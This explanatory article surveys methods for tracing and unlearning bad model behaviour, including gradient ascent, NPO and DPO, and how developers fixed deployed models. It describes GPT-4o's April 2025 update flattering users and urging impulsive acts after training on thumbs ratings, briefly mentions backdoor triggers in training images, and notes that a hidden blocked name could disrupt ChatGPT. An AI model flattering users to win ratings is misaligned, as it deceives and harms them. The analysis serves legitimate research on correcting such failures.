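| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 72.0% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 72.9% |
| Reverse the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% | 68.5% |
| Reverse the labels of the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.7% | 68.2% |

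Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and reversing their labels reduced them by 78%. But reversing these labels lowered the mathematics score about as much as reversing the labels of random pairs did, which suggests that many of the 30,000 labels had been correct. Removal is therefore safer when a developer can't check each pair.

When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, a simpler method worked better than their ranking. Having a language model rank the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one reduced the rate of harmful answers to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for their ranking. The largest reduction, to 1.2%, came from removing all the data from four of the twenty language models that had written the dataset's answers. These were the four that a variant of the researchers' ranking implicated most.

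Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for the language-model judge. The $30 excludes retraining and the search for the 150 prompts. To find those prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates with a language model and sampled 100 answers to each one in each of four conditions, or about 3.2 million in total. A developer with one user report would need to do similar work first, or use a method that needs fewer examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can use a single affected test example to trace a fault to deliberately corrupted training data.

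Xiao and Aranguri tested one harmful behaviour in one family of models and searched only the preference data. A leaked phone number or a passage from a novel more often comes from the much larger set of text a model first trains on, so tracing it would be a different and probably harder task.

### When some of the bad data remains

A developer who traces a failure will rarely find all the data behind it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied how much it needs to find. If $S_m$ is all the bad training data and $S_f$ the part that the developer has identified, the share identified is

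$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

They tested image classifiers with two kinds of bad data. In the first, they added a small pattern to 1% of the training images and gave those images a wrong label, so that the model learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. In the second, they swapped many labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

Retraining without the identified images is the usual standard for deletion, but it did not correct the first fault at all until the developer had identified at least 80% of the bad images. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the 50,000 training images is 500, so about 100 unidentified bad images were enough to preserve the fault. For the swapped labels, retraining helped gradually as the developer found more of them. Other methods that continued training on the remaining data had the same weakness, because that data still contained the unidentified bad images.

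Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter much more for the identified images than for the rest, needed far fewer examples. It removed the effect of the pattern when the developer had identified only 10% of the bad images, but it reduced accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10. It did not reduce the confusion caused by the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found evidence that a few parameters were responsible for most of the pattern's effect, while the confusion between classes was spread across many.

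They also tested medical images with only two possible labels, tumour or no tumour. Pushing the model away from the wrong label worked well there, even when the developer had identified few bad images, because only one other label was possible. Most chatbot answers have countless alternatives, so pushing a model away from a bad answer gives it much less guidance.

These results may not carry over directly to language models. The experiments also assumed that the identified images were a random sample of the bad ones, and Goel and colleagues left faults found through user feedback or red-teaming for later work. Those faults are not a random sample, but a developer can partly compensate by also inspecting randomly chosen training data, which may reveal bad examples that no complaint would have led to.

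## Training a model on what it should not say

A language model writes one token at a time, and its probabilities for the next token add up to one. If training makes a bad token less likely, other tokens have to become more likely. Methods for training on a forget set differ mainly in how long they keep lowering the probability of the bad output and in what replaces it.

### Penalising single tokens

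In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced an early method to stop language models from repeating themselves, rather than to prevent harm. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing.

Ordinary training makes $-\log p$ as small as possible, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each unwanted token $c$:

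$$-\log(1 - p(c)).$$

The penalty is about 2.3 when the model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. A model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the penalty with respect to the unwanted token's score is $p(c)$, the token's probability, so training pushes the score down less as the token becomes less likely.

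At first the researchers penalised any token that had already appeared in the text, which required no labels. They then had the model write continuations and penalised the tokens in repeated phrases. This second method is closer to using a forget set, because the model learns from its own bad outputs. It substantially reduced repetition in under 1,500 training updates. In both versions they continued ordinary training on real text, so the model always had positive examples.

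The penalty does not control which tokens gain the probability that the unwanted token loses. At full strength, if the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, training raises the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method because irrelevant tokens can gain probability too.

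Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, addressed the problem by choosing a replacement for each token. For every token in a bad reply, their method samples another from the model's own most likely predictions. If $s^-$ is the score of the bad token and $s^+$ that of the replacement, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right).$$

Training raises the replacement and lowers the bad token, and the push fades once the bad token's score is well below the other.

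The replacement word comes from the model itself, so it can also be harmful. Yao and colleagues describe asking a model without alignment training how to hurt people, when its most likely next words are all weapons. In such a case, the CRINGE loss could make one weapon less likely by making another more likely. The loss also penalises every token in a bad reply, including harmless words such as "the". Adolphs and colleagues trained on good replies at the same time, which should limit both problems.

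Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the process. They trained a classifier on the original examples, used it to label new replies from the model, and added these to the training data. Two rounds significantly improved chatbots with 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They mention the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in BlenderBot 3 as a possible source of examples, so the idea of training on user reports is older than the 2023 claim about their cost.

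### Three losses at once

Yao and colleagues dropped the requirement for good answers to the bad prompts. At each step $t$, their method changes the model's parameters $\theta$ using three losses, with weights $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}.$$

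Let $L(x,y)$ be the ordinary prediction loss for output $y$ after prompt $x$, which is the sum of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the output. The forgetting loss reverses its sign for every pair in the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_f} L(x,y).$$

Ordinary training moves down the slope of $L$ to make a text more likely. Training with this loss moves up the slope to make the text less likely, so researchers call the method gradient ascent. Yao and colleagues found that the method worked much better when they applied it only to the output, not the prompt.

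The random-reply loss trains the model to answer the same bad prompts with unrelated text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_f} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} L(x,y').$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is a collection of replies from the normal dataset. A model can stop producing a harmful answer because it unlearns that answer or because it loses the ability to write sentences. The random replies are grammatical, so training on them should help the model keep that ability. They can also help when the gradient on the bad output is very small, because gradient ascent alone then changes the model very little.

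The last loss protects ordinary behaviour. On prompts from the retain set, it compares the original model's probabilities for each next token, $h_{\text{orig}}$, with the current model's, $h_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_r} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x,y_{<i}) \,\|\, h_\theta(x,y_{<i})\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the direction used here, it becomes large if the new model gives almost no probability to something the original model was likely to write. Yao and colleagues found that continuing to train on normal answers alone did not preserve ordinary behaviour well enough.

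They also found that the loss on the forget set was a poor guide to when to stop training. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, it had climbed above 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers. The model stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, probably because a harmful question has many harmful answers, and a model can become very unlikely to give the one in the forget set while still giving others. But after 1,000 batches of gradient ascent alone, the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer".

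### Fewer harmful answers and many blank ones

Yao and colleagues tested three models on 200 harmful prompts that were not in the forget set. The table gives the share of harmful answers and the diversity of the text, which is the share of distinct tokens. Both versions of the method include the KL loss.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: gradient ascent | Harmful: random replies added | Diversity: original | Diversity: gradient ascent | Diversity: random replies added |
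|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

The method worked on prompts the models had not trained on, but many of the answers were blank or nonsensical, as the low diversity scores suggest. Adding random replies kept the text varied only in the smallest model. It made Llama 2's text far more repetitive, so a developer can't rely on random replies to prevent empty answers.

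Yao and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B with full RLHF, which took about 50 times as long as unlearning. It left 15 of 200 answers harmful (7.5%), compared with 14 for unlearning with random replies and 6 for gradient ascent without them. In the paper, they claim better alignment performance than RLHF, but in later slides they call it comparable, which is fairer. On prompts from the forget set itself, RLHF left 4% of answers harmful and unlearning with random replies left 6%. The RLHF model also wrote varied text throughout. The researchers used mostly default settings for RLHF and tried it only on the smallest model, so a more careful attempt might have done better.

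The classifier that judged the answers is another reason for caution. It was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the forget set and the harmful test prompts. Yao and colleagues see this as a reason to trust it. The classifier probably does recognise that dataset's kinds of harm well, but it could miss harm in an unfamiliar form, and fragments of nonsense are unlike the answers it was trained on. A blank reply also gets the same harmfulness score as a useful refusal.

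The researchers measured ordinary behaviour with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that they also used as the retain set. A reward model rated the answers about as highly after unlearning as before it. This is encouraging for factual questions, but they did not test whether the models became worse at tasks such as writing code or summarising a document.

When Yao and colleagues replaced the random replies with a single reusable positive example, "I can't assist it.", most of the blanks disappeared and the replies became readable. OPT-1.3B again gave harmful answers to 3% of the unseen prompts, but its diversity score was 0.82. Yao and colleagues also suggest keeping the training unchanged and using software to replace nonsensical outputs with a fixed sentence.

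Blank output is less of a problem in the *Harry Potter* test, because the aim is to stop the model from continuing the book. The share of attempts that drew copied text from Llama 2 fell from 81% to 1% or less, though most outputs became one repeated character. The researchers counted an output as copied if it was similar enough to the book. This measure was unreliable because it could count invented text as copying. After OPT-1.3B trained on other novels, its score on unseen passages rose from 20% to 76%. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the model writing longer text related to *Harry Potter*, which they call pure hallucination.

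### Recognising a style of question

After Llama 2 unlearned wrong answers, its rate of false answers fell from 45.5% to 8.5% on misleading questions that were not in the forget set. This is harder to explain, because a model that stops giving the wrong capital of Australia has learned nothing about the capital of Canada.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a difference in question style may explain the result. The forget set came from HaluEval, whose questions are deliberately misleading, while the retain set contained TruthfulQA's more straightforward questions. A model could learn to distinguish the two styles and stop answering misleading questions. It would then score well on new HaluEval questions without having learned to identify which of its answers were false.

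The outputs support this explanation. With random replies added, Llama 2's diversity score on the unseen misleading questions was 0.005, so it wrote almost nothing but repetition. The 8.5% of answers that still counted as false can't all have been normal sentences, because if they had been as varied as the original model's answers, they alone would have raised the average diversity to about 0.04. Yao and colleagues counted an answer as false if its text was sufficiently closer to a known false answer than to the correct one, which can give odd results for meaningless text.

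This matters for user reports because people usually report errors on ordinary questions. Suppose a developer collects 500 wrong answers about opening hours, dates and drug interactions, and builds a retain set from similar questions that the model answered correctly. Wording no longer distinguishes the two sets. The model may learn to avoid only the 500 recorded answers, or it may stop answering both kinds of question. A fairer version of the experiment would use a retain set that includes misleading questions the model answers correctly, then test whether the model still answers similar ones.

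Even on the reported question, the model may give another wrong answer. If training makes "Sydney" unlikely as the capital of Australia, the next most likely answer might be "Melbourne".

### Why gradient ascent runs away

Gradient ascent makes $\log p$ as small as possible, but $\log p$ has no lower bound. It keeps falling as $p$ drops from a hundredth to a millionth and beyond, so training has no natural endpoint.

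Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already almost stopped producing, because the slope of $\log p$ with respect to a token's score is $1-p$. At a probability of 0.5, gradient ascent and the unlikelihood penalty both push with a strength of 0.5. At 0.01, gradient ascent pushes with a strength of 0.99, and the unlikelihood penalty with only 0.01. The same parameters produce all the model's other text, so the unnecessary changes from gradient ascent damage ordinary answers.

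In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the rapid decline of a model under gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They trained a Llama 2 model on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions about each, and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to its goal at the sixth training step and then got rapidly worse. A developer could stop early, but they found no pattern in when the best step came. Adding ordinary training on the retain set did not prevent the decline.

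They proposed NPO as a remedy and derived it from DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For each answer, let $r$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model before training. The DPO loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. A forget set has no preferred answers, so Zhang and colleagues removed that term and doubled the result:

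$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its slope with respect to $\log r$ is

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

The probability under the original model is fixed, so $\log r$ changes by the same amount as the log-probability that gradient ascent pushes down. For each example, NPO therefore pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, with the push multiplied by $W$. The next table shows how $W$ changes as the bad output becomes less likely.

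| Probability of the bad output, relative to the start | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0005 |
| One ten-billionth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.000000002 |

For the second row with $\beta = 0.1$, $r^\beta = 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.63$, and $2 \times 0.63 / 1.63 \approx 0.77$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tests unlearning in models that handle images and text, uses $\beta = 0.9$. With that value, the push almost disappears once an output is a hundred times less likely.

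These reductions are less extreme than they look, because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers. An answer of 100 tokens becomes ten billion times less likely if each token's probability falls by about 21%, and a hundred times less likely if each falls by about 4.5%. With a large $\beta$, NPO could nearly stop training on a long answer after barely lowering its token probabilities, so a reworded version of the same bad advice might remain likely. This may help explain why NPO hardly reduced attack success on Llama 2 in Feng and colleagues' experiments, although gradient ascent also achieved little there unless the examples were carefully selected.

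Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a simple classifier with two possible answers, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget set has no more examples than each input has dimensions, and that the examples have little in common. Fifty reports of the same bug would not meet the second assumption. The experiments on TOFU suggest that NPO's advantage also holds in language models.

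### Fluent answers that are wrong

On TOFU, unlearning succeeds if the model answers like one that never learned about the forgotten authors. A statistical test compares the two models' answers, and its p-value is the forgetting score. A score above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference, but it does not show that the models are the same.

When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed this threshold. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed while largely keeping the model's general ability. With carefully chosen weights, it passed even at 50% and 90%. The comparison uses each method's best point during training, and a developer could identify that point only with the retrained model that unlearning is meant to replace.

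Adding some training on the retain set improved both forgetting and general ability, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that this training preserved the form of a good answer while NPO removed the facts. The resulting model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong details.

That is close to ideal for deletion, because a model that had never read about an author might also guess, but for someone who reported a false answer it would be another failure. Yao and colleagues object to such results, arguing that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. They criticise Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's earlier method for forgetting *Harry Potter* because the model might then describe Harry Potter as an actor or a writer. A developer who uses NPO on reported errors should therefore check that the new answers are true, since the old answer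 can disappear without the error being fixed.

NPO is still used. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent that doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

### Removing the comparison with the original model

In NPO, $W$ is always 1 at the start of training because the current model is still identical to the original. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) found that NPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent early in training and can do much of its damage then.

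They also found that NPO distributes unlearning poorly across answers, lowering the probability of every answer, even those that were already unlikely. On TOFU, its forgetting score was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 for the shorter half. This is a disadvantage for user reports, where a false answer may be only a name or a date.

Their method, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss and divides by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

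$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the current model's probability for the whole answer. The strength of the push now depends on how likely the answer still is, and early in training it is greater for short answers. The developer also no longer needs to run the original model for this part of the loss.

The table gives their results for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. The last column shows how much of the correct wording the model reproduced when answering questions about the authors it was supposed to remember.

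| Model | Forgetting score | General ability | Overlap with correct answers on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO forgot better than NPO and did slightly less damage. But both methods roughly halved the overlap on authors the model should have remembered, a loss that barely shows in the score for general ability. Answers about real-world facts hardly changed, so the damage fell mainly on material similar to the forget set. If the same happens with user reports, correcting one medical answer may weaken other medical answers while leaving answers about geography intact.

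Another benchmark, MUSE, tests whether models can forget news articles. NPO and SimNPO both nearly eliminated word-for-word copying, but a score for knowledge of the articles' content fell only from 62.9 to 56.9 with NPO and to 44.8 with SimNPO, compared with 33.3 for a model retrained without the articles. Either method might be enough to resolve a complaint about copied text, but neither would satisfy a request to remove the information itself.

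### Learning from good answers too

KTO learns from ratings of single answers and doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Zhang and colleagues describe its loss as similar in form to NPO's. On TOFU, KTO did not reach the 0.05 threshold when the model had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. That test measures deletion, so it gives little indication of how well KTO would correct bad advice.

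DPO needs both a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, and a language model can now easily write the good one. The good answer can take up the probability that the bad answer loses. If a model told a user to take revenge on a friend, the developer can pair that advice with a reply about how to talk to the friend. Training then teaches the model the difference between two responses to the same situation, so it is less likely to avoid the subject altogether.

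On TOFU, models trained with DPO often answered even common-sense questions with "I don't know" or something similar. Models trained directly on "I don't know" had the same problem. These results are a reason to avoid using one refusal as the preferred answer for every prompt, but they do not show how DPO would perform with specific, well-written answers.

Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between $\log r_w$ and $\log r_l$. If the good answer becomes ten times less likely and the bad one a thousand times less likely, the loss improves as much as if the good answer had stayed as likely as before and the bad one had become a hundred times less likely. The loss can therefore improve while the model moves away from both answers towards some third one. A developer can guard against this by also training the model to imitate the good answer and by reading its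 outputs.

The earlier experiments with safe refusals, revised answers and added positive examples also support using replacement answers. None of them compared NPO with DPO on the same reported failures, using a good answer written for each failure. That comparison would show how much a developer gains from the replacements.

### False answers as replacements

The abstract of *LUNE* calls its method "negative-only", but the method trains on replacements. Its loss is

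$$-\log P(y^- \mid x),$$

where $y^-$ is a statement such as "The capital of France is Lyon". The paper explains that minimising this loss makes $y^-$ less likely. In fact, it makes $y^-$ more likely, because this is the ordinary loss for teaching a model to produce a text. The old answer, "Paris", loses probability because "Lyon" gains it.

LUNE trains only a small addition to the model. It leaves each original table of weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, so the new weights are $W_0 + AB^\top$. This technique, called LoRA, typically cuts the number of parameters to train to between 0.1% and 1% of the original number, which saves memory. A developer can also undo the change by removing the addition. Each example still has to run through the whole model, so processing it takes nearly as much calculation as training all the weights would. Much of the time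 saving the paper describes comes from using fewer examples and fewer passes through them.

On RWKU, a test of forgetting real-world facts, LUNE stopped a 7-billion-parameter model from giving the old answer in 88.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for NPO and 68.9% for gradient ascent. It also preserved more of the model's general performance. But the measure counts any answer without the forgotten fact as a success, even a new falsehood such as naming Lyon as France's capital, which is no improvement for a developer correcting reported errors.

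In a further experiment on replacements, statements that clearly contradicted the old fact gave the 88.5% success rate. Hedged statements, such as "Paris may not always be considered France's capital", gave 78.0%, and loosely related or irrelevant ones gave 65.3%. The same pattern may hold when the goal is a true answer, in which case a clear correction should work better than the random replies of Yao and colleagues. The experiment did not test this, since all the clear statements were false.

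### When negative examples are enough

Negative examples are enough when almost any other output would be acceptable. They work best when a model continues a novel word for word, because nearly any different continuation solves the copying problem and the developer doesn't need to write one. Repetition is similar, which may be why unlikelihood training was first used to reduce it, although that method also used ordinary text to keep the model fluent.

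Private data is a riskier case, though it looks equally easy. If a model gives out a woman's phone number, an unlearning method that leaves it giving fluent but wrong answers might lead it to give out another number, which could belong to someone else. A blank reply or a short refusal would be safe, and the refusal would be clearer.

For plainly harmful requests, a fixed refusal may also be sufficient. Yao and colleagues' results with "I can't assist it." suggest that one sentence can replace thousands of blanks. A fixed refusal works poorly when the user has a legitimate need behind the question. Someone who asks about revenge may want help with a friendship, and someone in acute distress should get a reply written for that situation. In these cases, the developer needs specific positive examples and someone who can judge whether they are good.

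False answers almost always need a replacement. A model trained only to avoid one false date can still give many others, so training corrects the error only if it teaches the model to give the right date or say that it doesn't know. If no reviewer can establish the right answer, training the model to admit uncertainty on that question is safer than suppressing the false answer without knowing what will replace it.

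## How developers correct models in use

Training a corrected model takes time, and meanwhile the old one keeps giving users the bad answer. So developers also use faster fixes that leave the model unchanged. One is to edit the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The times in the table are rough estimates, except the one for a rollback, which took OpenAI about a day in 2025.

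| Fix | Time needed | What it affects | Use of reported examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase or name | Minutes to hours | Answers in the product that contain the text | Supply the text to block |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Every conversation in the product | Help engineers write the instruction and test it |
| Retrain a filter | Days | Requests or answers like those in its training data | Become labelled training data, often with variants |
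| Train the model further | Weeks | The model's behaviour wherever people use it | Go into a forget set, show which prompts need better answers, or become tests |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Everything that the update changed | Provide evidence against the update |
| Withdraw the model | Days to months | Everything that the model did | Provide evidence against the model |

The fastest fixes are also the least precise. Blocking a phrase misses the same statement in other words, and a new system prompt affects every conversation, though the great majority never had the problem. A filter can be more selective, and training one may be the quickest way to train on a new report. Peng, Michael and colleagues trained a filter on variants of just one example of each kind of jailbreak, and it stopped nearly all similar attacks.

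A company can also act on the conversation or the user. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* that OpenAI staff kept finding dangerous answers about biology after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved, which stops those users, but the model can still give someone else the same answer. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

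### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write certain names. Answers broke off with an error message when they reached "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake, and removed the block. Another blocked name was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had generated false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery.

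The block only stopped ChatGPT from showing the names. The same models reportedly still wrote them for programmers who used OpenAI's API, so whatever had led a model to invent a conviction for Hood was still there.

To block a model from generating text about a person, an engineer needs only the person's name from a user's report, and doesn't have to reproduce the failure or find its cause. If a model falsely calls someone a murderer, as ChatGPT did with Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a block could stop the accusation within hours, long before any retraining.

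A filter that blocks a person's name also removes every true statement about that person and about everyone else with the same name. It can miss an accusation that identifies the person by job and town. Someone could also hide a blocked name in a web page to make ChatGPT break off when it summarises the page. A name filter is reasonable as an emergency measure, but leaving it in place prevents discussion of the person without correcting what the model would otherwise write.

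### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

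An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

which is true for any $w$ above one third. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training reinforces, even though both signals score the answers exactly as before.

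OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but neither of its two accounts gives the real weights or compares the update with a version trained without the ratings. In the earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the later one, it more cautiously described the ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed, and said they "likely" amplified the shift.

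Several checks before the release failed to stop it. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and others were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

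A small group of users then tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI chose these results over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions were vague but more independent of the training signal.

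OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. After watching early use and other signals, including user feedback, it concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but it did not say how many had complained or how much weight it gave their complaints relative to its other evidence.

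The rollback was so fast because OpenAI still had a version it considered acceptable. The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved. Rolling back is much less useful against a failure that has been in the model for several versions, since the developer may have no good version to return to.

OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can measure them only roughly and the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy to its release tests, gave more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

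### Ratings as a target and reports as evidence

User feedback probably helped cause the GPT-4o failure, and it then helped reveal the problem. Its effect depended on how OpenAI used it. Ratings used as a training target change the model without anyone checking whether the user was right, but when a developer treats reports as evidence, a person or another judge examines the answers and decides what, if anything, needs to change.

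Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a business plan, is correctly told that the sums don't add up, and presses thumbs-down. If the rating feeds directly into the reward, training makes such honest replies slightly less likely. If a reviewer reads the report first, they will see that the answer was good and keep it out of the forget set. Another user may give a thumbs-up to lavish praise for the same plan. A reward based on ratings would reinforce that praise, but a reviewer who read the exchange would mark it as a negative example even though nobody had complained.

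OpenAI is probably right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but positive feedback seems to have been the greater danger in this episode. Sharma, McCain and colleagues later found the same weakness in ratings of Claude, where users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

A developer who uses ratings directly as a reward avoids the work of reviewing reports, but also skips the step that separates the model's failures from true answers that users disliked.

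### Correcting answers to people in distress

The GPT-4o episode made OpenAI pay more attention to people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, OpenAI reported a much larger correction for conversations in which users show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the model. These signs appear in a very small share of messages, so the company could not rely on ordinary use alone to find failures.

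OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it defines the possible harms, measures where they occur, checks its definitions with outside specialists, trains the model and changes the product, and then measures again. The definitions are detailed guides to good and bad answers. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

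Such a guide helps reviewers agree, and it also helps the company decide what to train the model to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The desired answer takes the fear seriously, states that no aircraft can do this, offers ways to calm down and suggests people to contact. Training a model only to avoid agreeing with the delusion would not teach it to do all of this.

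OpenAI used real conversations and user research to find where problems arose. Recorded failures also shaped its test sets, though it doesn't say how many came from user reports. The only training examples it describes in any detail are positive ones, the ideal answers that clinicians wrote.

OpenAI released the updated GPT-5 model to users on October 3, 2025. The table shows how much less often it gave undesirable answers, according to three kinds of evidence that OpenAI reported. The first column is calculated from automatic test scores, in which the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

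| Subject | Automatic tests, compared with August's GPT-5 | Estimated real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% fewer | 65% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% fewer | 65% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 94% fewer | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer |

All three kinds of evidence point to a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. The automatic grader applied the company's own guides, which had also shaped the training, so it may have favored answers that closely matched them. The clinicians judged more than 1,800 answers and found smaller gains. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figures don't show that the other two columns are too high. OpenAI introduced other safeguards along with the new model, and the estimates for real use may include their effects.

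The correction had few visible side effects. Most scores on OpenAI's other safety tests rose, but the score for extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. The three-point rise in false answers is probably too large to be chance on a test of that size, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the training on distress caused it.

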